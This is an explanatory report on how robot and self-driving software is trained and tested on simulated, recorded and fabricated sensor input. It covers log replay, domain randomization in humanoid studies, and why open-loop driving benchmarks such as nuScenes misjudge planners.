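# Training and testing robot software on simulated or recorded input, and the gap to real-world deployment

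## What simulated and recorded input is, and why copies of a model run on it

A robot's perception software estimates from sensor data where the robot is and what is around it. Developers train and test this software largely on computer-rendered images, video generated by neural networks, and logs recorded months earlier by other robots, rather than on live data from the robot's own sensors. The practice goes back at least to the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau used a mixture of simulated and real road images to train a neural network to steer a vehicle. Makers of driverless cars, drones, walking robots and robot arms now all do it. They run copies of a model on such input and infer from the results how the copy inside a real robot will behave. The inference goes wrong when differences between simulated and real conditions change the robot's behaviour. Roboticists call these differences the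 reality gap.

This report distinguishes live, recorded and fabricated input. Live input is current sensor data from the robot that will act on it. Recorded input is sensor data measured earlier and played back to the software. Fabricated input is sensor data that was computed, generated or edited rather than measured.

### One camera frame, from lens to motor

When a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian at the kerb, its camera chip turns the incoming light into a grid of brightness values. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels in three colours holds about 6.2 million numbers. The perception software takes in this grid, often with readings from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and reduces it to a short list of objects. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical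 format from work at Uber's self-driving unit. Each object gets a class label, a box drawn as if from above, and predicted positions at half-second steps for the next three seconds.

A motion planner reads the list and chooses a path. In robot learning, the planner is called a policy, a function (usually a trained network) that maps the robot's inputs to its actions. Its output rarely goes straight to a motor. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the 2026 Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems, describes the layers in between. A low-level controller converts a target speed or position into an electrical signal, often through proprietary filters, and the motor's driver circuit adds a delay of hundreds of microseconds. The car then slows down, and because the camera moves with it, the next frame differs from the one it would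 have captured at the old speed.

Some developers combine perception and policy in a single network that turns pixels into steering commands. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, argues against the pure form of this design in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), because engineers find it hard to see how such a network reaches a decision. The design also gives testers fewer places to substitute simulated or recorded data for real data.

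### Where a tester can replace the live input

The simplest place to replace live sensor data is at the sensor's connection. In log replay, a tester runs the software on recorded sensor data, unchanged and in order. *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies*, a guide from the car-industry standards body ASAM, describes the procedure. An engineer first sets a criterion, such as the percentage of objects that the software must detect. A test designer then searches petabytes of recordings for those that match the conditions in which the function is supposed to work. The software runs on these recordings, preferably many at once, and the engineer compares its outputs with reference labels. Testers can also corrupt the data to see how a failing sensor or a faulty network connection would affect the software.

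Engineers can also feed the same recordings to the chip that will be used in the car. ASAM prefers replay in software alone early in development, because it scales easily, and replay on the target hardware later. A full hardware-in-the-loop rig adds a simulator, which receives commands from the real computer on a bench and computes its next input. Such a rig can reveal that the computer is too slow for its task, which running a copy of the model on a fast server would hide.

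*Repetition, Replay, Replica* (Eisemann, Neis and colleagues, 2024) reviewed how researchers on automated driving use the term "re-simulation" and found no settled definition. The more useful sense is replay combined with a simulator, so that the scene can depart from the recording. Waymo (2026) published an example in February. The run first follows a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way, then switches to camera and lidar images from a learned world model, a network that generates the next sensor input from past inputs and the robot's action.

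A simulator can also build the whole scene from three-dimensional models and compute what each sensor would measure there. This takes a lot of labour. Wong and colleagues note that CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, started with two towns made by artists and 4.3 kilometres of drivable road. If a car has several kinds of sensor, the simulator must render their data consistently, so that a pedestrian in the image also appears in the lidar data at the right distance.

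The easiest method uses no sensor data. A test engineer sketches the objects and their movements, which takes minutes, and gives the list directly to the planner as if perception software had produced it. The weakness is that the list contains none of the errors real perception software makes, such as missing half-hidden pedestrians or reporting objects that don't exist. These tests therefore never show the planner braking hard for an object that isn't there.

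Wong and colleagues tried to fix this by training a network to imitate the errors of a real perception system. On 1,000 recorded scenes, they compared the paths a planner chose using the imitation with those it chose using the real system's output. With perfect lists, the planned position three seconds ahead differed from the one based on real output by 9.5 centimetres on average. The imitated errors reduced that difference to 5.6 centimetres, while simple random noise increased it to 15.9 centimetres.

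The collision figures are more informative. In some scenes, the planner, working from real perception output, chose a path that would have hit something. No car moved; a computer checked the paths against the recorded objects. Perfect lists reproduced 58% of those collisions, imitated errors 74%, and random noise 93%. But random noise also produced roughly 170 spurious collisions for every 100 real ones, compared with about 14 for imitated errors, as calculated from the overlap figures that Wong and colleagues report. Imitated errors were therefore the best method and gave a usable signal, but they still missed about a quarter of the collisions.

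### A car that brakes early

In a closed-loop test, the software's actions change the input it receives next, and in an open-loop test they don't. For example, if the software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, an open-loop test still gives it the recorded input, while a closed-loop test gives it the input that the slowed car would sense.

Suppose the recorded car was driving at 15 metres per second towards a stalled lorry and then braked hard, at 6 metres per second squared. A tester replays the log through a newer version of the software, which commands the same braking half a second sooner. On a road, the newer version would stop 7.5 metres further back from the lorry. In the replay, the next frame still comes from the recorded car, which is still doing 15 metres per second, so the new version receives images in which its braking has had no effect, and it may well brake harder in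 response. The tester learns that the new version reacts sooner to this scene, but can't tell from the log whether the driver behind would have stopped in time, because that driver was responding to the recorded car's later braking. Waymo compares this kind of test to "stepping into a video replay", with traffic that moves but does not react to the car.

Closing the loop means working out where the car is after each command and producing the frame a camera there would have captured. No camera was there, so the frame has to be fabricated. This lets a tester see the effects of each command, but it replaces measured data with fabricated data, and replaces more of it the longer the simulated car stays off the recorded path.

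### Numbers without a certificate of origin

All of these substitutions work because the software receives only a stream of numbers, and nothing in the stream proves where they came from. The 6.2 million values of a frame may come from a camera chip, a disk or a renderer. Given the same values and the same internal state, a network with fixed weights computes the same result, apart from small rounding differences between chips. Timestamps and speed readings don't prove the source either, because a test rig can supply them too. Fabricated frames may have statistical quirks that camera frames lack, but whether a model can use these as evidence of a test is a separate question.

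A copy's response to a given input is therefore good evidence of how the deployed copy would respond to the same input. Most of the difficulty in testing on simulated or recorded input lies in establishing whether the deployed copy will receive that input, or similar ones, on a future drive, because the copy's response is no evidence of this.

### Why developers run so many copies

The weights of a trained network, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are stored in a file. A developer can put the file on one car or on ten thousand servers, and the copies on the servers need only computing time, though that is still a constraint. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's largest models are too big to drive a car in real time or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles in the cloud. Waymo therefore trains smaller "student" models to reproduce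 what the large ones do.

One use for the copies is checking each release against old cases. A change that improves how the software handles cyclists may worsen how it handles roadworks, and engineers can't drive every old route again to find out. They can, however, run the old and new versions on the same stored recordings overnight. Simulation also makes experiments repeatable, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, which is never fully possible with real robots.

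Simulation also avoids the danger of acting out safety-critical scenes on real roads, which Wong and colleagues call costly and "even unethical". Waymo gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. A company could wait years for enough of these events, and it would want to test its software before the first one happened.

Simulation is also used for training. A policy that learns by trial and error has to fail many times, and real robots are expensive, slow and need people to pick them up. Modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics chips, faster than real time. Aljalbout and colleagues credit this with much of the recent progress in walking robots, and with drones that have beaten human racing champions.

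Waymo has driven far more miles in simulation than on public roads. Leftlane News' *Waymo reaches 10 million real-world miles, 10 billion in simulation* (2019) gives a ratio of 1,000 simulated miles to each real one. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reports tens of billions of simulated miles and tens of millions on public roads, a ratio of the same order of magnitude.

The newest figures are vaguer. In August 2026 Waymo described an AI "Critic" that looks for bad driving in "millions of road miles traveled each week (and tens of billions in simulation)". El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 271.3 million driverless road miles up to the end of June and about 50 million more each quarter, or some 3.8 million a week. "Tens of billions" means at least 20 billion. If that is a weekly figure, as the wording suggests, Waymo simulates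 at least 5,200 miles for every mile it drives. If it is a running total, the ratio is about 70 to 1. That ratio changes little with the newer road total of over 300 million miles, which Alphabet's chief executive gave in late October, according to Sina's *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026).

The weekly reading fits better with the 2023 statement, since Waymo was already claiming a total of tens of billions of miles then. But driving 20 billion miles a week at 30 miles an hour would take about four million simulated cars running round the clock at real-time speed. That is conceivable if most scenes are lists of objects, but much harder to believe if the simulator renders camera and lidar data for each car. Waymo does not say what it counts as a simulated mile.

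A high ratio of simulated to real miles is weak evidence of safety, because a million simulated miles may all cover one junction with small variations. Waymo writes that there is "no substitute" for miles driven with nobody at the wheel, because simulation may oversimplify novel situations. Tesla has long gone further, arguing that only real driving reveals the cases nobody would think to simulate.

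### What makes up the reality gap

Aljalbout and colleagues separate two quantities that people often run together. The reality gap is a property of the simulator: for the same situation and the same action, how far do its next state and its sensor readings diverge from the real ones? The performance gap also depends on the policy. If $\pi$ is the policy and $J(\pi)$ its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, then

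$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

A crude simulator can still yield a small performance gap if the policy tolerates the differences between simulation and reality. Domain randomization aims to produce this tolerance by varying the simulator's appearance and physics at random during training. Conversely, an otherwise accurate simulator can yield a large gap if the policy earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics. Because $J$ is an average, the gap can be zero even when a policy fails in one set of scenes in simulation and a completely different set on the road, which limits the formula's use in safety testing.

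The survey traces the reality gap to many causes, including sensing. Many simulators add the same bell-curve noise to every depth reading, whereas a real depth camera's readings get noisier with distance and are missing in patches along the edges of objects. Recorded input avoids this problem because a real sensor took the measurements, but some of the problem returns when a fleet changes its cameras. Contact physics is another well-known weakness of simulators. To save computation, they reduce the contact between a gripper and an object to a few points with simplified friction, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip when real materials deform.

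Actuation causes trouble because most simulators let a motor deliver the commanded force at once. Real motors lag and their gears have play, so fast movements come out late or jerky. Timing also differs, because messages inside a simulation arrive almost perfectly, while on a physical robot some arrive late or get lost. After a long enough silence, many robots gradually stop, a behaviour that simulators almost never include. The last cause is other agents, since simulated people tend to follow set movement patterns with a few basic reactions, and a policy can learn to rely on, say, a pedestrian who always steps back. Contact and motors probably matter most for a robot arm, and sensing and other road users for a robotaxi.

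Developers seldom publish measurements of the gap between their own simulations and reality. Waabi, a self-driving company, is an exception. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, who also worked on the 2020 perception study, claims in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) that the company's simulator has a "realism score" of 99.7%. The score comes from Waabi's own paired tests, which check whether a robotaxi drives the same way in simulation and in reality. But each simulated run in a paired test needs a matching real one, so the score is unlikely to cover scenes that are too dangerous to stage.

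## Training robots to see on rendered images

In late 2025 a humanoid robot walked back and forth between two tables, putting down one object and picking up another at each stop. *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA and three universities trained the robot's policy entirely in simulation, on rendered images, and put it on the robot without further training on real data. The robot was a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid with 29 body joints, three-fingered hands and an off-the-shelf colour camera. A month later, largely the same team reported on DoorMan, a policy that opens doors, in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025).

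### From random textures to a Rubik's cube

Both projects rely on domain randomization, a technique several years older. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The detector located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp things in a cluttered scene. The researchers reasoned that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to the model like "just another variation".

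OpenAI extended the idea from appearance to physics. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) varied friction and other physical properties while a simulated five-fingered hand learned to turn a block. The policy then worked on a physical hand. Fixed randomization ranges were not enough for a Rubik's cube, so *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced automatic domain randomization, which generates increasingly difficult simulated conditions as training continues.

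OpenAI reported that the hand solved the real cube 60% of the time, and 20% of the time from the hardest scramble. *Cube Controversy*, an item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the 60% applied to cubes that needed 15 rotations or fewer, and the 20% to those that needed 26. An ordinary algorithm picked the moves, so the failures came from handling the cube. The hand also carried LEDs for a motion-capture system, which a robot in a home kitchen would not have.

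### A teacher with the exact state

Learning from images by trial and error is slow, because the simulator has to render a picture for every robot at every step. VIRAL therefore splits the training into two stages. A "teacher" policy first learns the task without images, using data from the simulator. At each step it receives 226 numbers, including the exact positions of objects and tables relative to the robot and the forces on its fingertips. The real robot can supply half of these numbers, such as its joint angles, but it can't directly measure where the objects and tables are. Xue and colleagues trained the teacher on 16 graphics processors (GPUs), which simulated 32,768 robots at once.

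The teacher outputs small changes to the commands for HOMIE, an existing controller that moves the legs and keeps the robot upright. The teacher only has to learn where to walk and how to move the arm and fingers, which is a much smaller problem than also learning to walk and balance.

Even so, the teacher needed a lot of human help. Its reward is a weighted sum of about three dozen hand-written terms, for things such as lifting the object and not letting it lean. People also steered the simulated robot through the task 200 times. Each training episode starts from a snapshot of one of those runs, so the teacher can practise grasping before it has learned to reach the table. Its success rate reached nearly 95% with the snapshots but stalled below 10% without them.

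### A student with only a camera

The second policy, the "student", is the one that goes on the robot. It receives a colour image of 108 by 192 pixels and readings that the real robot also has, such as the angles of its body joints. It gets no object positions and no fingertip forces. Its training consists of matching the teacher's action in the same situation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \rho}\left[\,\lVert \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o^{\text{teacher}}) - \pi_{\text{student}}(o^{\text{student}}) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

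Here $\pi$ stands for a policy and $o$ for its input. The two policies get different inputs describing the same moment, and the loss is the squared difference between their actions.

The choice of $\rho$, the collection of moments on which the student and teacher are compared, mattered a lot. If the teacher always drives, the student only gets images from well-executed runs. Its first mistake on the real robot then puts it in a position for which it has no example. So the student drives in half of the simulated runs, mistakes included, while the teacher supplies the action it should have taken. Xue and colleagues report that a student trained only on the teacher's runs reduced its loss faster but did poorly both in a second simulator and on the real robot. This phase used 64 GPUs with rendering on.

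Copying a teacher limits how well a student can perform, as DoorMan shows. Its teacher opened simulated doors 80 to 90% of the time, but the student levelled off at 50 to 70%. The teacher reads the handle's position from the simulator and doesn't need to keep it in view, so a student that copies it faithfully can lose sight of the handle. Xue and colleagues added a third phase in which the student practised by itself in simulation, with success or failure as the main signal. Its success rate rose to between 81 and 86%, depending on the type of door, and it learned to position itself so that the handle stayed in view.

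### Varying what can't be measured and measuring the rest

During the student's training the simulator redraws its settings at random. These are some of the ranges that Xue and colleagues list for VIRAL:

| Property | Range during training |
|---|---|
| Image brightness (in a quarter of cases) | 0.7 to 2 times normal |
| Surrounding light | indoor, clear, cloudy, night or studio, from any direction |
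| Floor | wood, carpet, masonry, metal, stone and others |
| Table surface | wood |
| Table height | 65 to 67.75 cm |
| Camera position | up to 2 cm off on two axes, 5 cm on the third |
| Camera angle | up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) off |

The team also varied the delay between taking an image and delivering it to the policy. On the real system, the policy ran on a desktop computer, so each image had to reach that computer before the robot could react.

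Some differences were too large to cover with random variation, so the team measured them instead. The G1's finger motors have high gear ratios, which made the simulated fingers move quite differently from the real ones. The engineers closed and opened the real hand, sent the same commands to the simulated hand, and adjusted the simulated hand's stiffness, damping and inertia until the joint movements matched. The camera's mounting also differs from one G1 to the next and can drift over time on a single robot, so they aligned the rendered and real views by eye and used randomization to cover the remaining error.

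Another option is to give the student input that simulators reproduce better. *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) keeps the teacher and student but replaces colour images with depth maps, so the simulator doesn't have to reproduce colours or textures. Real depth readings also have flaws, so the team used a separate network to compute depth from pairs of camera images, and found that this substantially reduced the mismatch with simulation.

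### On the real robot

VIRAL's robot completed its cycle in 54 of 59 consecutive attempts, or 92%. The phrase "up to 54 cycles" in the paper's abstract can be misread as an unbroken run. With 59 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%. A cycle took 20.2 seconds, so at a 92% success rate the robot would fail about once every four minutes.

Xue and colleagues also had people do the task by remote control, through the same balance controller. An operator with over 1,000 hours of practice succeeded every time and took 21.4 seconds per cycle, while a beginner with about an hour's practice succeeded 73% of the time. DoorMan opened real doors 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert operators and 60% for beginners, and finished 23 to 32% faster than the operators. The DoorMan paper's text doesn't include the number of attempts behind these rates, so the three-point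 difference between DoorMan and the experts may be due to chance. The operators also wore a virtual-reality headset and, according to Xue and colleagues, often misjudged the force of a spring-loaded handle or hinge, so they sometimes failed to open doors that a person standing there would open every time.

VIRAL also reports that the robot kept completing the task when the team changed the lighting, tablecloth, table height, starting position and objects. It supports this with videos but gives no success rates for these changes, so the 92% figure applies to one set-up.

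*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) later varied the surroundings, training a G1 to walk up to a bowl and pick it up in about 150,000 different simulated scenes. The policy first learned by imitating a hand-written script that had access to the simulator's state. Imitation levelled off at 67% success in simulation, even with three times as many demonstrations, and further training by trial and error raised this to 83%. On the real robot, in rooms not used in training, the final policy succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts.

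### What each ingredient was worth

The NVIDIA teams removed parts of their recipes one at a time, and randomization proved to be worth a great deal. For DoorMan, Xue and colleagues trained policies with different amounts of visual variety and ran each one on simulated doors it had not met before. These are the success rates in per cent, from 120 attempts per setting:

| Variety during training | Push door, lever | Pull door, lever | Push bar |
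|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain grey surfaces) | 10.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Solid colours, varied light | 67.5 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| All textures, fixed light | 73.3 | 55.8 | 76.7 |
| 10% of textures, varied light | 79.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| All textures, varied light | 85.8 | 80.8 | 85.0 |

Solid colours and changing light provide most of the gain, and going from a tenth of the textures to all of them adds only 3 to 8 points. Light matters most for opening the pull door, which takes the longest sequence of movements.

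VIRAL lost less without randomization, with its policy keeping 65% of the full version's success rate. One possible reason is that its images pass through DINOv3, a network Meta had already trained on an enormous number of photographs. The policy therefore learned its task "entirely in simulation," but relied on a vision network trained on real images. Tobin's team, by contrast, deliberately used no pretraining on real images.

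VIRAL's results also depended on computing power. Its teacher levelled off far below a useful success rate with one or two GPUs, however long it trained, but exceeded 90% with 8 to 16. More GPUs mainly made the student's training faster and steadier.

Both teams measured the benefits of randomization in simulation, and Xue and colleagues tested VIRAL with every randomization switched on. A policy trained on varied images will naturally do better on varied images from the same simulator. These results don't show how much each ingredient adds on a real robot, and *FetchMan* suggests that a change that makes a policy somewhat worse in simulation can matter more there. When Rayyan and colleagues replaced DINOv3 with SigLIP, another pretrained image network, success fell from 67 to 42% in simulation and to zero in ten attempts on the real robot. A policy that commanded absolute joint positions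 instead of small changes scored 45% in simulation and also failed all ten real attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, but a policy with a true success rate of 42% would fail all ten in only about one in 230 such tests.

### When reality is one more sample

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a compact mathematical form of domain randomization. With the network written out as $f_\theta$, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize an expected loss:

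$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x,e}\left[\, l\big(f_\theta(o(x,e)),\, y\big) \right]$$

The variable $x$ stands for what matters to the task, such as the position of a cup, and $e$ for what doesn't, such as its colour. The simulator renders the image $o(x,e)$. The right answer is $y$, which in VIRAL is the teacher's action, and $l$ measures the error. If $y$ does not depend on $e$, the network does best by learning to ignore $e$.

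The formula averages over settings $e$ drawn from a distribution that an engineer chose, so a real room counts as one more sample only if its setting lies inside that distribution. In that case, training has reduced the error at that setting, or at least near it. If the setting lies outside, the loss contains no term for it, and a policy can reach a perfect training score while being useless in that room. VIRAL's tables varied in height by less than three centimetres, so its training score is no evidence of how it would perform at a table ten centimetres higher, however many thousands of lighting conditions the simulator went through.

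Random sampling cannot vary a property if the simulator has no variable for it. Aljalbout and colleagues give the battery as an example. Its voltage drops under load, which reduces the torque the motors can deliver, but simulators rarely include this. Wear and heat are other common omissions.

A policy can still work in conditions outside the range it was trained on. VIRAL was trained only on wooden tabletops and apparently coped with tablecloths, perhaps because the random shifts in image colour had covered much of the difference. According to *Cube Controversy*, OpenAI's robot hand kept manipulating the cube with two fingers tied together and while wearing a glove, conditions it had not met in simulation. Akkaya and colleagues found signs that policies with memory adapt during a run, which would partly explain these results. The developers only learned that the policies could handle these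 conditions by testing them on the physical hand or robot.

Making every range very wide would hurt the policy, because many of the properties that engineers randomize affect the correct action. If the camera tilts by 0.1 radians, an object 60 centimetres away appears to shift by about 6 centimetres, so the same image requires the arm to reach somewhere else. If the policy can't work out the tilt, the best it can do under a squared-error loss like VIRAL's is to average the correct actions for all the tilts that fit the image. This average may be wrong for every one of them, and wider ranges make it worse. The policy can avoid part of the problem by inferring the tilt from the table edge or its own arm, and a memory of recent moments also helps, but this takes a larger network and more training. Calibrating the camera first helped because it reduced the remaining error, so a narrower range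 could cover it.

### Mixing in real data

The other way to capture what a simulator leaves out is to train on real and simulated runs together, which roboticists call co-training. Real runs include the effects of actual friction, camera noise and a draining battery, even if nobody thought to model them. In VIRAL, Xue and colleagues themselves doubt that simulation alone will produce general-purpose robots. They write that a few days of good human demonstrations often beat months of simulator work for a specific task.

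In *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of simulated demonstrations for a pair of small, table-mounted robot arms. They turned panoramic photographs of real rooms into simulated scenes, then generated variants with different furniture, lighting and objects. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded 37% of the time in new scenes and 35% with new objects. Replacing half of the real demonstrations with simulated ones from these variants raised the success rates to 55% and 48%. The gain was smaller, to 48% and 40%, when the simulated half varied only in lighting and texture.

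A humanoid study from October 2026 is less encouraging. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-HLM*, took the opposite route to broad randomization and rebuilt the actual test room from smartphone pictures, in about seven hours and for $23 in software costs. They then trained a G1 for three household tasks and ran each policy 60 times on the real robot:

| Training data per task | Real-world success |
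|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations | 46.7% |
| 100 simulated | 43.3% |
| 800 simulated | 66.7% |
| 100 real and 400 simulated | 46.7% |
| 100 real and 800 simulated | 53.3% |

The same number of real or simulated demonstrations worked about equally well. The 800 simulated demonstrations did better because there were more of them, which is a fair advantage, since the system produced them faster than people could collect real ones. Adding the 100 real demonstrations to those 800 didn't help and may have hurt. The success rate fell from 66.7% to 53.3%, but that is a difference of only eight successes out of 60 and could be chance.

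Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in a small experiment on picking up a banana, using 25 real demonstrations for one half of a table and 25 simulated ones for the other. A policy trained on both sets succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts across the two halves. The team then replayed the simulated movements on the physical robot and replaced the rendered images with those from its camera, leaving the action commands unchanged. The retrained policy succeeded in all 10 attempts. The simulated movements were good enough for the real robot, and the problem was the rendered images, even though the team had built them from photographs of the same room.

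## Scoring driving software on recorded drives

Researchers have tested a lot of self-driving software on recorded drives, partly because images from a real camera contain no rendering errors. In the early 2020s the most popular test used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short drives, mostly from Boston and Singapore. The software received the sensor data from one moment of a drive and planned a path for the next three seconds. Its score depended on how closely that path matched the one the human driver had taken. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small network that received no camera images scored about as well as the leading systems.

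### How the test measures a path

Each planned path has six points, half a second apart. The main measure is the L2 error, the straight-line distance between a planned point $\hat{p}_i$ and the point $p_i$ that the human-driven car reached at the same time. Zhai and colleagues average it over the first $k$ seconds,

$$L_2(k) = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{2k} \lVert \hat{p}_i - p_i \rVert$$

and then take the mean of the results for one, two and three seconds.

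The other common measure is the collision rate. A program places a box the size of the car at each planned point and checks whether it overlaps a vehicle or pedestrian in the recording. The program usually draws these obstacles on a grid of half-metre squares. Zhai and colleagues found this grid so coarse that about 2% of the human drivers' own paths count as collisions, although none of those drivers hit anything. The better planners in their comparison had collision rates well below 1%.

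A good path can also get a poor L2 score. If the human driver changed lanes and the planner stayed in its lane, the planned path may end three metres from the recorded one without endangering anybody.

### A network without cameras

Zhai and colleagues' network takes in 21 numbers that describe the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its current speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. It has two hidden layers of 512 units and about 283,000 weights, which is tiny for a driving network. Its average L2 error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, the best camera-based planner in the comparison. VAD had fewer collisions, 0.14% against 0.19%, but the difference is two or three of the 4,819 test cases.

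The command revealed part of the answer, because the test sets it from the recording, choosing "left" if the car ended up more than two metres to the left within three seconds. But VAD received the same command, and the small network's error was still only 0.35 metres without it.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected to another input, the car's past path, which came from a human's driving and which they thought might also leak the answer. They removed it and trained a similar network, Ego-MLP, on the car's current motion and the command. They also scored every system with the same program. This was necessary because, as *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) points out, the code for VAD computes both measures differently from the code for UniAD, another leading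 camera-based system. Li and colleagues added a third measure, how often the planned path crosses the edge of the road:

| System | L2 error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP (own motion, no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD (cameras and own motion) | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD (cameras and own motion) | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD (cameras without own motion) | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
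| UniAD (cameras without own motion) | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Driving straight at the current speed gave a lower L2 error than both camera systems did when those systems had no information about the car's own motion. The road-edge results make more sense, because Ego-MLP left the road almost twice as often as the full version of UniAD.

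Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank images. Its ability to detect objects fell to zero, but its L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed reading, with the images intact, raised the error to 3.19 metres. The blank-image result is stronger evidence of a problem, because any planner would do badly with a false speed. Blank images also raised the collision rate from 0.33 to 0.54% and road-edge crossings from 2.47 to 3.71%, so the cameras were contributing something, but L2 error, which researchers used to rank their systems, hardly changed.

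The main reason is that people mostly drive straight. Li and colleagues classed 73.9% of the nuScenes data as straight driving, where the current speed and direction are enough to predict the next three seconds quite well. Turns made up only 13% of the test scenes. When they also trained their own planner to recognise road markings and edges, its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. But its L2 error on straight roads doubled, and its average error and overall collision rate got worse, so a team judging by the averages would have rejected the change.

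Developers could also improve one score while making the software less safe. UniAD's final step bends the planned path away from other road users. In tests by Li and colleagues, this step reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51%, but road-edge crossings rose from 1.72% to 7.83%.

### Open-loop winners that drove badly

NuScenes can't show how these planners would have driven, because no car follows the paths they plan. NuPlan, a later collection of 1,300 hours of driving, comes with a simulator that can test the same planner in both open loop and closed loop. The simulator gives the planner the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images, so it tests planning alone. In the open-loop test, the planner's score depends on how well it predicts the human driver's path over eight seconds. In the closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds and loses points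 for collisions, leaving the road and failing to make progress.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on both tests. These are some of their scores out of 100:

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 |
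| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 38 | 77 |

The order is almost reversed. PDM-Open, which had the best open-loop score, is a small network that receives the centre line of its route and its own motion but nothing about other vehicles. The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 for following the car in front at a safe distance, drove better than every learned planner in the comparison. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan's own tests, warns that this formula may have an unfair advantage, because the simulated traffic uses a similar one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the formula still scored 76, and the best learned planner 73, when the other cars followed their recorded paths.

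Dauner and colleagues also showed that the open-loop score has little to do with driving. They kept the first two seconds of each path planned by PDM-Closed and used a small network to make the rest look more like a human's. NuPlan's controller uses only those first two seconds before the planner supplies a new path, so the car drove exactly as before. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, while the closed-loop score stayed at 92. An early version of this hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. It scored 93 on both closed-loop measures, against the runner-up's 89 and 88, although its open-loop score was slightly lower than the runner-up's.

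### Why errors vanish in a replay

Suppose a planner always aims half a degree too far to the right while the car travels at 15 metres per second. Under the formula above, its L2 error is about 16 centimetres, well below the 29 centimetres of the small network without cameras. Every recorded frame comes from the human driver's position, so the planner's score never gets worse.

On a road, nothing moves the car back, so if the planner doesn't correct itself, the car is 79 centimetres off after six seconds. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, that puts the wheels of a 1.9-metre-wide car on the line. The camera's view, from the edge of the lane and at a slight angle, is now one that the recording doesn't contain. Human drivers are seldom in that position, so the training data has few examples of recovering from it, and the planner becomes more likely to make another mistake.

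Giving a planner information about the car's past motion can make this worse. In a replay, that motion is a human's smooth driving, but in a closed loop it results from the planner's own decisions. Adding two seconds of past motion to the input of one version of PDM-Open raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 and cut its closed-loop score from 51 to 38. In one example from Dauner and colleagues, the planner extrapolates its own errors until the car leaves the road.

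Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get when a program learns by copying an expert. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of a mistake at each step in the situations that the expert's driving leads to, which is what a replay can measure. A drive has $T$ steps, and each bad step costs one point. In the worst case, a single mistake takes the car somewhere so unfamiliar that every later step goes wrong too, so it costs at most $T$ points. The first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, each time with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, which gives

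$$\text{extra cost} \le T \times \varepsilon \times T = \varepsilon T^2$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 300$, or 30 seconds of driving at ten decisions per second, the limit is $0.001 \times 300^2 = 90$ bad steps. If mistakes did not compound, the expected number would be $\varepsilon T = 0.3$.

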